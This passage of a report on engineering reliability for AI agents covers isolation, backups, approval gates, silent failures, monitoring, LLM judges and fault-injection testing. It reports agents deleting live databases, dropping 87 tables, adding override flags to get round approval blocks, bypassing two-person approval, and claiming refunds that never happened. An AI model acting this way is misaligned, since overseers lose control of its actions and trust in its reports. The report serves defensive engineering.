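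Giving an agent a narrow credential does little good if it can also get a broader one. The agent at PocketOS sent its command directly to Railway's API, and an agent with a command line and an old token could do the same even if it also had Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through that server but overstates the protection by writing that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". Madden is more cautious about Prisma and acknowledges that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly.

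### Separate live and test systems

If the test system has its own accounts, keys and network, a mistaken command can't reach the live system. Just labelling a system as a test environment isn't enough. PocketOS had a test environment, but the token worked everywhere in the account. In the Prisma case, the live database was treated as disposable because its address was in the wrong place.

Software can also check which database it has reached. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database recording the version of the database's structure, and refuses to apply a change planned for a different version. Madden writes that this catches wrong addresses, but it would probably miss one if the test and live databases had the same version, as they might just after a release. A marker that identified the database as live would be a more direct check.

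Separation also has drawbacks. The shop has to maintain a second system, and the test data may lack the unusual orders that cause trouble in real use. Some agents, such as those that repair running services, need access to the live system because that is where the problem is.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but keeps it for a set time. This protects against mistaken deletions by an agent or a person, even one with full permission, if someone notices before the time runs out. A busy shop would probably notice missing order records within minutes, but might not notice for months that last year's tax records were gone.

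The delay also has to cover every way of deleting the data. Railway applied it to deletions made on its website but not to the route the agent used. Even now, a delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect against a command that empties the database but leaves the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing data on Railway this way, though it isn't clear whether an agent was involved. The first reply on the forum said Railway could do nothing unless the user had made or enabled backups.

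### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The shop could copy its database every night to storage under a separate account that no agent has a key to. It would still lose the day's changes if a failure happened at three in the afternoon. Railway's documentation describes an alternative called point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives the database's log of changes and can restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

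Restoring a backup can itself cause data loss. On Railway, restoring a volume backup removes all newer backups, so an agent that restores one from last month could destroy yesterday's. Railway keeps the previous volume and waits for the user to review the change before applying it.

A restored database may also no longer match other companies' records. After Crane restored the three-month-old copy, newer customers were missing from his database, but the payment company Stripe continued to bill them. Refunds the shop sent after its last backup would also be missing from a restored database, and its agents might send them again unless they first checked with the provider. The shop should also practice restoring its backup. Otherwise, like TV4, it may discover only after a deletion that the backup has failed.

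### Approval for named actions

The harness or the tool can also require a person's approval for particular actions. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that detects popular coding agents and asks for explicit confirmation before running "migrate reset", which wipes a database. The July 2026 loss happened through "migrate diff", a different command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. A list of dangerous commands covers only those that someone recognized as dangerous in advance. A rule based on effects, such as requiring approval for anything that drops a live table, would cover more, but the software would have to work out what a command will do before running it.

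An agent may also get around the approval. Madden notes that when a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. In one case he cites, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables. Prisma 8 lists the exact changes that would destroy data and accepts approval only for those, but an agent can still add the approval option itself. Crane therefore proposes a confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as one sent to a person's phone.

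An agent's permissions can also let it act without approval. Wang, Zhu and colleagues summarize an incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval for live changes. A cloud service in mainland China was then offline for about 13 hours.

Even when a person is asked to approve every request, they may stop reading the requests carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny. They also cite findings that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails. In some cases from their own collection, supervision lapsed while the agent still seemed to be working well. This evidence is good reason to expect approval fatigue with agents, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues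 give no figures for how quickly it sets in or how many bad requests people then approve.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that even careful reviewers would fail without aid, because agents can produce more kinds of behavior than such reviewers can respond to. They rely on a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to correct. The argument is theoretical, and how soon reviewers reach their limit depends on the task.

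The more requests a person has to approve, the less time she has to check each one. Suppose the shop handles 500 refunds a day and a clerk has two hours to approve them all. She has about 14 seconds for each, too little to open the order and compare the amounts, and 99% of the requests are correct anyway. If the harness sends her only the 20 refunds that exceed 100 euros, she has six minutes for each, but she won't see smaller mistakes, such as the 80 euros sent for one broken lamp.

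The shop can further reduce the number of approval requests by requiring approval only where other defenses don't work. Delayed deletion suits most deletions because it takes a clerk's time only when something has gone wrong. Her approval is more valuable for large payments and emails to many customers, because the shop can't reliably take these back.

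## Failures that raise no alarm

A backup or a delayed deletion helps the shop only if someone notices the loss in time. Suppose the records agent's key for the order system expires, and the agent starts telling customers it can't find their orders. The shop's monitor sends each agent a test message every minute. All four still answer, so the dashboard stays green even though nobody is getting refunds.

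*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud that raised no alarm. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own failure detector reports it as healthy. In some incidents, virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. The detector missed this because each machine's regular "alive" signal went through the host computer and didn't need the broken connection. Recovery began only after a customer complained.

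Gray failures can also defeat spare capacity. If one copy of the order system crashes, the software sends lookups to the other copies. But a copy that keeps running and returns incomplete records stays in use. If one of n copies is faulty and a case makes m lookups, each at a random copy, the chance that the case meets the faulty copy is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

If one of three copies is faulty and each lookup picks a copy at random, the chance that at least one of ten lookups reaches the faulty copy is 98 percent. Adding copies lowers the chance of reaching any particular faulty copy, but makes it more likely that some copy is faulty.

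Automatic repair can make matters worse. In one Azure incident, a storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that distributed the data. The program kept sending data until the server crashed, then restarted the server and sent more. A detector eventually took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

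### When an error becomes a report

In an ordinary gray failure, the monitor receives no sign of trouble. A language model can add a false sign that all is well, because it may treat an error message in its input like any other text and write a confident report based on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls such failures "fail-plausible".

Wu operates a personal assistant that collects notes, summarizes them and sends the results through chat apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs and uses models from eight providers. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

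| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the live machine | 1 | A missing standard command made every tool look unavailable |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program searched for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An alert gave only a general error code, although the original reply named an exhausted quota |
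| Error turned into a false report | 4 | The assistant reported a "platform crisis" that didn't exist |
| Skipped operating step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The 60-day silence belongs to the last class. The operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty output looked like a normal result.

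The "platform crisis" began with a nightly job that looked for patterns across about 290 notes. The job first had a model extract the important points, then had a model combine them. It went wrong as follows:

1. Text copied from the web contained an invalid character.
2. The program that wrote the request to the model failed at that character and sent only part of the request.
3. The software in front of the model rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
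4. A logging function wrote the error message to the same channel from which the job read its results. The job therefore stored error messages as if they were points from the notes.
5. The job asked a model to find patterns in the stored text. The model wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

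Wu repaired several of these links, but the decisive repair was a small change that sent log messages to a separate error channel, so they could no longer mix with the data. The refund service could fail in the same way if an error from the order system ended up in a ticket's delivery notes. An agent might then tell the customer that the delivery company was having technical problems.

In another incident, the assistant saved a system alert in the user's chat history. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model told him to change his computer's security settings. A third false report came from a simple fallback script that ran after a model call failed. The script sent leftover headings as if they were a weekly review and recorded that the model had worked. Ordinary software can therefore produce false reports too, though a script's leftover text is easier to recognize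 as false than a model's fluent analysis.

Agents also report success when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on a customer service test. In 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that was not in the database. On telecom tasks the share was only 3 percent. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, but a single domain can't establish the cause.

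### Thirteen hours without a reply

In the shortest of Wu's silent failures, the user received no replies from the assistant for 13 hours. After handling an alert, an agent wrote "task complete" notes to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file name, but the software running it reserved the file for a special purpose. If the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgment whenever nothing needed attention. The model then answered every message with that acknowledgment, which the message gateway removed before delivery because users had no need to see it.

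Every part did what its developers had intended. Wu's remedy was to stop the agents' general file tools from writing to reserved files.

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer keeps people from noticing. In the 13-hour silence, the trigger was the agent's choice of file name, the amplifier was its ability to write to a control file, and the concealer was the gateway, which removed the only visible sign that something was wrong.

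The division helps developers choose a repair. They can't foresee every invalid character or unlucky file name, but they can separate errors from data and protect control files. According to Wu, every failure that came back had been repaired only at the trigger. For example, two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one program, an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight others.

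### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Meanwhile, 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 automated configuration checks mostly kept passing.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the daily automated audit could have prevented them. As it stood before each incident, the audit could not have fully prevented any of them, but it could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it had no check for that type of problem. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audit would at least partly block 13 of the 15 kinds of failure.

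The selection of incidents explains much of this contrast. Wu counted only silent failures, which excludes any that a test or audit caught, so the study can't show what share of all failures the tests catch. It also leaves out failures that were still hidden when it ended, so the longest silences may exceed 60 days.

The evidence also comes from one system, and its operators, Wu and a Claude model that also helped write the paper, classified the incidents themselves. No independent annotators checked the classes or the judgment that 13 kinds of failure were now blocked. The 70 percent may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and a business with thousands of customers can't read every reply. But the account of what happened in each incident doesn't depend on these percentages, and Wu published the full analysis of each one.

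In a later paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate the way a reader spots false reports. Wu built five rules from past incidents and had a language model examine any text that the rules flagged. The rules caught all six known examples of false reports and flagged none of four sound ones, but they missed all four false reports of a new kind. The program raised no alarm in 12 days of live use, so its accuracy in practice is unknown.

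A program that reads only delivered digests can't detect one that never arrives, although a person waiting for it could notice. Of 24 incidents in the enlarged collection, 16 left no text for such a program to read. The program also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document broke off mid-word.

### What monitoring needs to record

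To find the cause of a failure, the shop needs a trace, a connected record of everything that happened in a run. The intake agent's ticket, the records agent's lookup and the provider's receipt should all carry the same case number, even though different programs produce them. The trace should also preserve original error messages. In Wu's case of the exhausted quota, three layers of software each shortened the provider's reply, so the alert that reached a person no longer contained the cause.

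Many logs record only each agent's output. If a payment agent refunds too much because part of its instruction was lost before reaching it, such a log makes that agent look at fault. Only a record of the agent's input would show the omission.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this information helps. They recorded 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including every input, output and tool call. They also kept metadata, such as each agent's instructions and the structure of the system. A model then searched the record for the agent and the step responsible for the failure, with these results:

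| What the record contained | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Full records contain customers' messages and payment details, so the shop has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

**Source labels** show where each piece of input came from and how far to trust it. Wu's assistant made one of its false reports after it received a list of new research papers with no explanation of the list's purpose. It wrongly reported, as news, that the user's own project had been released. Wu now labels every source with one of five credibility levels and removes system alerts from chat histories. After Wu added these labels and stricter instructions, certain kinds of unsupported claims fell by 53 to 92 percent in one job. That comparison had no control group, so other changes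 may have contributed.

**Comparing the declared state with the actual state** reveals work that never happened. Wu's audit compares the list of jobs that should run with the machine's real schedule, which would expose a listed job that nobody had scheduled. For the refund service, a nightly program could compare the day's closed tickets with the payment provider's list of refunds. Software that only looks for errors would miss such gaps. In 3 of 19 test scenarios in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), a LangGraph workflow skipped a step and finished without an error or a warning. The paper promotes a rival design, so the scenarios may not be typical.

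The comparison should only report differences, at least at first. Wu's program also corrected them automatically and caused three incidents, partly by adding duplicate entries to the schedule.

**Independent alarms** keep working when the system they monitor fails. Wu's message gateway once stopped for nine hours, and three safeguards also failed. A quiet-hours filter held back the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program wrote a warning to a log that nobody was reading, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was running. Alerts about the gateway now take a different route, but the assistant and its monitoring still run on one computer, so both stop when it shuts down.

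A monitor can also test the system as a customer would use it, as Huang and colleagues recommend. The shop could submit a small test refund every hour and check whether the money arrives. This would have exposed the expired key that the test messages did not detect. Too many such tests would add load to a system that may already be under strain.

### Testing the alarms

If an alarm has never gone off, the system may be healthy or the alarm may be broken. Wu therefore tests each check by deliberately creating the problem it should detect, which applies fault injection to the alarm instead of the agent. In one such test, a new check didn't react because the program looked for the code of some checks in the wrong field. As a result, 67 checks had passed every time for months without running any code.

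Later reviews of the same system found more alarms that did not work. One was supposed to report when no language model was available, but it searched the logs for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase itself. A weekly health report had shown no problems for three months, but it was testing the last backup model instead of the main one.

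To test the whole route, the shop could mark a test ticket as paid without sending any money, then see whether the alert reaches a clerk. Checking only that the program produced an alert would miss a quiet-hours filter that blocks it later. Even if the alert arrives, the test covers only the kind of failure that someone thought to create.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Once people know a run has failed, they still have to find where it went wrong, which is often well before the step where the failure becomes visible.

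*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) turned this search into a standard test called Who&When. Experts marked the decisive error in each of its 184 failed runs, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

Current models find the decisive step about half the time when runs are fairly short. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 126 shorter runs. GPT-5.5 found the step in 45 percent of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45 to 50 percent, depending on the attempt. Random guessing would find it in about 12 percent.

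Errors are harder to trace in longer runs. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces an error backwards through the steps and considers which repairs would have prevented it. With five recent models, the method found the exact step responsible in 40 to 52 percent of the shorter runs but only 22 to 31 percent of the longer ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate model on shorter runs but ranked fourth on longer ones, and more capable models weren't clearly better.

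Errors are also harder to trace when the cause is further away. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well agents trace data errors to their source, GPT-5 found the cause in 88 percent of cases when it was one link away and 67 percent when it was three links away. GPT-5 also had somewhat more trouble tracing wrong values that set off no error than outright failures.

A user's complaint gives the search for a failure's cause a starting point. Jiang and colleagues applied their method to 50 runs from telecommunications work in which a user had objected to something specific. The method found at least one true cause in 47 percent of the runs, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes, so an engineer would have to check about four wrong steps for each correct one.

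Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which agent is responsible. Suppose the shop has the checking agent approve each amount before payment. The records agent writes 80 euros instead of 40, and the checking agent approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the records agent is at fault because correcting its step would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because catching that mistake was its job. Even with written rules, their annotators agreed only moderately well on which step was at fault (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Labels can also be clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues found that annotators had blamed the web-browsing agent for crashes in the harness.

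Rerunning the case from a suspected step gives better evidence than reading the log alone, but the gain is small. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rerunning raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30 to 33 percent. The shop would also need a safe copy of its system so that the reruns didn't send real refunds.

### When a model judges the result

Many developers have a second language model judge whether each run succeeded. The faults this judge can detect depend on what it reads. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge*, using 100 correct runs from a simulated refund desk and 300 copies that each contained one deliberate fault. In some copies, the agent paid the right refund but skipped the required eligibility check, so its reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run.

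When a fault left the reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching correct runs equally often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at noticing promises that the agent had invented in its reply. A smaller model flagged every correct run.

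Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most cases are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are faulty. At the rates in Mohammadi's test, the judge that checks each step would find about 43 of them. The test included only 100 correct runs, so this judge's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, which would add about 34 false alarms across the 950 correct refunds. The judge that reads only the reply would find about 31 faulty refunds and raise about 310 false alarms.

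The faults Mohammadi studied were clear violations of a written procedure in short, scripted runs. Natural failures are harder to judge. In Advani's tests, AI judges had to tell false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83, though it needed labeled examples from the same kind of work. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

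*OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which a judge gave credit without enough evidence, often because it mistook plausible text for completed work. Judges can be quite accurate when the result is visible. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge on each of four tests of phone-operating agents was right in 88 to 95 percent of cases. Some of the remaining errors occurred when a change, such as a deleted database entry, did not appear on the screen. A judge checking refunds should therefore have access to the payment provider's records.

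Even when a judge notes a problem, the warning may not reach anyone. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic quality gate failed none of the conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule.

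## Testing before release

A shop can look for many of these failures before customers encounter them, but ordinary trial runs find rare faults slowly. If the payment provider loses one reply in a thousand, a trial of 500 refunds has a 61 percent chance of seeing no lost replies. Testers therefore use fault injection, in which they cause the fault on purpose under controlled conditions and watch how the system responds. Some problems can be found without running the system. For example, comparing the shutdown limits of two products is enough to find a mismatch.

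### How to run a fault-injection test

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund service still pays exactly once when the provider's reply gets lost.

1. Define normal behavior in terms a program can check. For the broken lamp, the provider's records must show one refund of 40 euros, and the ticket must reach the status "closed" within ten minutes. The shop also decides in advance how much worse the service may do under the fault. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends such criteria for every failure scenario, including which fallback should start and how long recovery may take. Agents make this step harder. According to *FLARE* (2026), the description of what they should do is usually scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files.

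2. Choose the fault and its frequency. To learn how the service copes, the shop loses the reply in every faulty run. To estimate the harm in real use, it later multiplies the result by the real frequency of lost replies. Public bug reports can suggest which faults to include, as they did for Iannillo and colleagues.

3. Choose where to inject it. The test program must drop the reply after the provider has recorded the payment. If it drops the request on its way to the provider, no money moves, and a plain retry is safe.

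4. Run matched pairs. Each case runs once with the fault and once without it, using the same model, instructions and starting data. In the clean run, the messages should still pass through the test program, which leaves them unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did this in their study of damaged messages, so that the program itself couldn't explain a difference.

5. Confirm that the fault arrived. If the records agent gives up before anyone requests a payment, there is no reply to lose, and the run reveals nothing about lost replies. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, a fault-injection tool, checks the record of each run afterwards and leaves out those in which the fault never occurred. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault on the entry for the message or model call it affected, so an engineer can also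 follow what happened next.

6. Judge the result by the true state of the target. The shop counts the payments in the provider's test account and ignores the agent's closing message, because agents that pay twice usually report success.

7. Repeat. The same case can go well once and badly the next time, so the shop might run 20 different cases five times each. Different cases teach more than further repeats of the same one.

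8. Compare the pairs. Suppose 80 of the 100 pairs succeed both times, 15 succeed only without the fault, 3 succeed only with it, and 2 never succeed.

The success rate in this example falls from 95 to 83 percent. A lost reply can hardly help the service, so the three pairs that succeeded only with the fault show how much the outcome varies by chance. Chance probably also explains about three of the 15 pairs that failed only with the fault, which leaves about 12 failures caused by the fault. If the provider loses one reply in a thousand in real use, the shop should expect about one additional failure in 8,300 refunds. That estimate assumes replies get lost one at a time. During an outage, many get lost together, and the retries may overload the provider.

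### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) carried out most of these steps on a small scale. It used 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. A Reflexion agent also reviews its failures and tries to improve on them.

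Each task came in three versions: the original wording, a lightly reworded one, and one with additions such as irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. Each version ran with and without tool faults, and every combination ran twice, which makes

20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480

runs per model. When faults were on, the injector affected 17.5 percent of tool calls. Half of these faults were timeouts and temporary rate limits, which reject calls that come too quickly. The others were incomplete replies, changed schemas and outdated data. Another 320 runs compared individual kinds of fault with the mixture, for a total of 1,280. All of this cost less than ten dollars in model fees.

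A program graded the agent on the final state of the simulated database. In one task, the agent had to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. The program checked that the cheaper of two flights had a confirmed reservation in his name. The agent's choice of tools and its description of the result did not affect the grade.

Rewording lowered success rates more than Gupta's emphasis on faults would suggest. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original wording, even though half of those runs had faults switched on, but in only 141 of 160 with the heavier rewording. The lowest score on Gupta's scale, 84 percent, came from rewording and faults together. GPT-4o did about equally well at 82 times the cost.

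The finer comparisons rest on differences of only a few runs. Gupta reports that rate limits are the most harmful fault because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.75 percent) with rate limits alone and 77 of 80 (96.25 percent) with the mixture. Even rate limits and timeouts, the mildest fault, differ by only four runs, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two were equally harmful. The evidence that ReAct agents withstand stress better than Reflexion agents is similarly weak. With the heavier rewording, ReAct agents succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion agents in 69.

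The count of faults includes timeouts and rate limits, which produce an error message, but not replies with missing or altered data. The reported recovery rates, 81 percent for ReAct and 67 percent for Reflexion, therefore leave out the faults that agents are most likely to overlook. Gupta also advises developers to expect 70 to 80 percent in production when a benchmark shows 90, but the experiment did not measure any agents in production.

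### What the tools can inject

The choice of faults can determine whether an agent seems ready for release. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests agents on 12 kinds of fault in tool replies, ten times each. Across five combinations of model and agent design, agents passed 92 percent of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48 percent of those in which it returned poor data.

AgentChaos and *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) inject faults elsewhere. *MAS-FIRE* concentrates on mistakes in the agents' own work and in their cooperation, while AgentChaos simulates problems with the model provider.

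| | AgentChaos | MAS-FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Replies from the model's API, including the tool calls in them | Prompts, agents' outputs, and the routing of messages |
| Kinds of fault | Server errors, timeouts, and empty, shortened, garbled or wrongly formatted replies | 15 kinds, including unclear roles, lost memory, invented facts, wrong tool arguments and repeated messages |
| How often | Once, on every call, on 30 percent of calls, or on the first three | At set points in the run |
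| What it was used on | Five agent systems with up to four models | Three agent systems with two models |

AgentChaos injects faults by intercepting the network traffic between harness and model, so the agent's code needs no changes. Its 65 configurations consist of 48 combinations of six fault types, two targets and four frequencies, plus eight compound faults and nine tests of where in the run a fault occurs. Shortened replies did the most harm because they looked like valid output, and the tool's own diagnosis identified them only 4.3 percent of the time. Server errors and timeouts did less harm because agents noticed them and retried.

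The developers conclude that an agent system's design, not its model, determines its robustness. Their figures support only part of this. On a set of programming tasks, the success rate of MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed chain of agents, fell by 46 to 49 percentage points with every model, while the rates of the other three systems fell by 15 to 24 points. The developers also describe the ranking of the systems as identical across models, but their table contradicts this. A system in which agents debate their answers was the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2.

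MAS-FIRE can create faults that don't involve the network. It can put two conflicting roles in one agent's instructions, or have a second language model replace a fact in an agent's output with a plausible false one. Jia and colleagues tested MetaGPT on programming, Table-Critic on questions about tables, and Camel on web shopping, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. When they inserted a plan that could not be carried out, MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 solved only 44 percent of the tasks it had solved before. Table-Critic, in which one agent criticizes the work and another revises it, still solved more than 89 percent with either model. The review loop probably helped, but the systems also did different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

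In one test, Table-Critic's judging agent was told to trust the other agents without checking, and errors were then planted in their reasoning. GPT-5, the better model, kept 6 percent of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 71 percent, because GPT-5 obeyed the bad instruction and DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. A shop could not rely on a model ignoring bad instructions, since the same model may also ignore a refund limit. Instructions therefore need to be tested as carefully as code.

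Communication faults barely affected MetaGPT, which kept over 93 percent of its successes. MAS-FIRE's three communication faults repeat messages or send them to the wrong agents, and MetaGPT automatically filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages. None of the three faults simply deletes a piece of evidence. These two facts may explain why the result differs from the heavy losses that Zhou and colleagues found when they damaged messages.

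MAS-FIRE also shows why clean runs, those without an injected fault, need repeating. It ran each task only once per condition, and its score is the share of tasks solved in the clean run that the system also solves with a fault injected. With GPT-5, Camel solved 38 percent of its tasks in the clean run. If every task had the same 38 percent chance of success, Camel would solve only 38 percent of those tasks again in a second clean run, and the score would suggest severe damage even though no fault had been injected.

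### Faults in combination

Two faults that are harmless alone can do damage together. The double payment after a weekend happens only if there is a crash on Friday and the idempotency key expires before the retry on Monday. Testing each fault separately would not reveal the problem, because the provider recognizes a retry with a valid key, and an expired key does no harm if nobody uses it again.

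With 20 kinds of fault, there are

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At 100 runs per pair, the pairs alone would take 19,000 runs, and this counts neither the order of the two faults nor the steps at which they occur. In the AgentChaos tests, MapCoder's success rate fell by up to 86 points under compound faults, compared with an average of 49 across all configurations on the programming tasks.

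Testers therefore have to choose which combinations of failures to test. Zhou and colleagues point to two older tools for ordinary distributed software. FATE explores combinations of failures at the points where a program reads or writes data. Lineage-driven fault injection looks at what a correct result depended on and breaks the parts whose loss is most likely to spoil it. In the refund service, protection against a double payment depends on the key and on the harness's own record, so a test that breaks both should come before one that combines a slow order lookup with a misspelled name.

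*FLARE* applies coverage-guided fuzzing to teams of agents. Fuzzing means running software on many automatically generated inputs, and coverage guidance favors inputs that lead to behavior earlier ones did not reach. With agents, it is hard to decide what counts as new behavior, because nobody has a complete list of what a team of language models might do. Fuzzing can also detect only the failures its checks cover, and Wu's daily audit missed new kinds of failure for the same reason.

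### Checking every order of events

Fault injection tests a sample of what can happen. A program can sometimes check the rules agents use to share data against every possible case, within set limits.

If two agents each read a ticket and then save a changed copy, their four actions can happen in six orders. In four of those, both agents read before either saves, so the second save overwrites the first. If the first agent normally finishes before the second begins, ordinary tests may never show the problem. The number of orders grows quickly as agents are added. With three actions each, three agents can act in 1,680 orders and four agents in 369,600.

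A model checker searches through these possibilities. The "model" is a simplified description of the system, not a language model, and it lists the data, what each agent has read, and which actions the rules allow. From the starting state, the checker tries every allowed action, stores each new state it reaches, and repeats the process from those states until no new ones appear. In every state, it tests conditions that must always hold, for example that no agent's save erases a change that agent hasn't seen. If a condition fails, the checker prints the actions that led there, so developers can see exactly how the bug occurs.

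The description uses no language model and lets every agent take any permitted action at any moment, so the result covers anything a real agent might do through the protocol.

One example is *S-Bus*, the system that infers from network traffic what agents have read. It rejects an agent's save if something else the agent has read has since changed. For three agents and three data items, the checker covered 20,763,484 distinct states and found no violation. For four agents, its developer, Sajjad Khan, lowered the limits on versions and retries, and the checker covered 2,811,301 states. A full search with four agents has not yet been done. A separate machine-checked proof covers any number of agents, but it assumes one basic mathematical statement that the proof software could not derive.

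In the study that reproduced the lost update in deer-flow, Khan also used a checker to find failures. Besides stale reads, Khan described three ways overlapping work goes wrong. An agent may choose a tool that disappears before the agent can use it, an agent may build on a result that another agent later withdraws, or an agent's tool calls may take effect in the wrong order. For each of the four problems, the checker produced an example with only two agents and at most four operations. Khan then proved that a set of detectors flags these problems in a recorded history if and only if they occur.

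The detectors' proven guarantees hold only if a model always writes the same output when it reads the same data. Software can enforce this when it replays a recorded run, but a live model's output varies. One of Khan's three ways of coordinating agents has been proven to prevent stale reads, but only when every agent also writes something. On a workload in which some agents only read, 3 percent of runs still had an undetected stale read.

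The proofs for S-Bus cover the protocol, not the program that implements it. Khan tested the program alongside versions built on two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis. The tests produced 427,308 conflicts across all three and no corrupted saves. The proofs also cover only the reads that S-Bus can observe. S-Bus may not detect that an agent is relying on a price it remembers from earlier in its conversation.

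The proofs do not cover the content of the agents' work. In one of Khan's experiments, several agents wrote to the same piece of text, and a language model judged the result. With S-Bus, every final text contained contradictions, compared with 86 percent without it. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contribution as designed, including those that contradicted each other. In the refund service, a proven protocol could stop the payment agent from saving a decision based on an outdated ticket, but the agent could still read a current, correct ticket and refund both lamps.

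The description given to a checker can also include faults. *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, by Ezekiel and Lomuscio, describes a method that automatically adds faults to the description of a multi-agent system and then checks it. If the description allows "the reply gets lost" and "the key expires" at every point, the checker finds the Friday crash without anyone having to think of it. The checker can only combine faults that someone has put into the description.

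### Simulated customers and systems

Testing how agents judge a case requires customers for them to talk to, and testers usually have a language model play the customer because this is cheap and repeatable. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer service test, with people and kept the agent the same.

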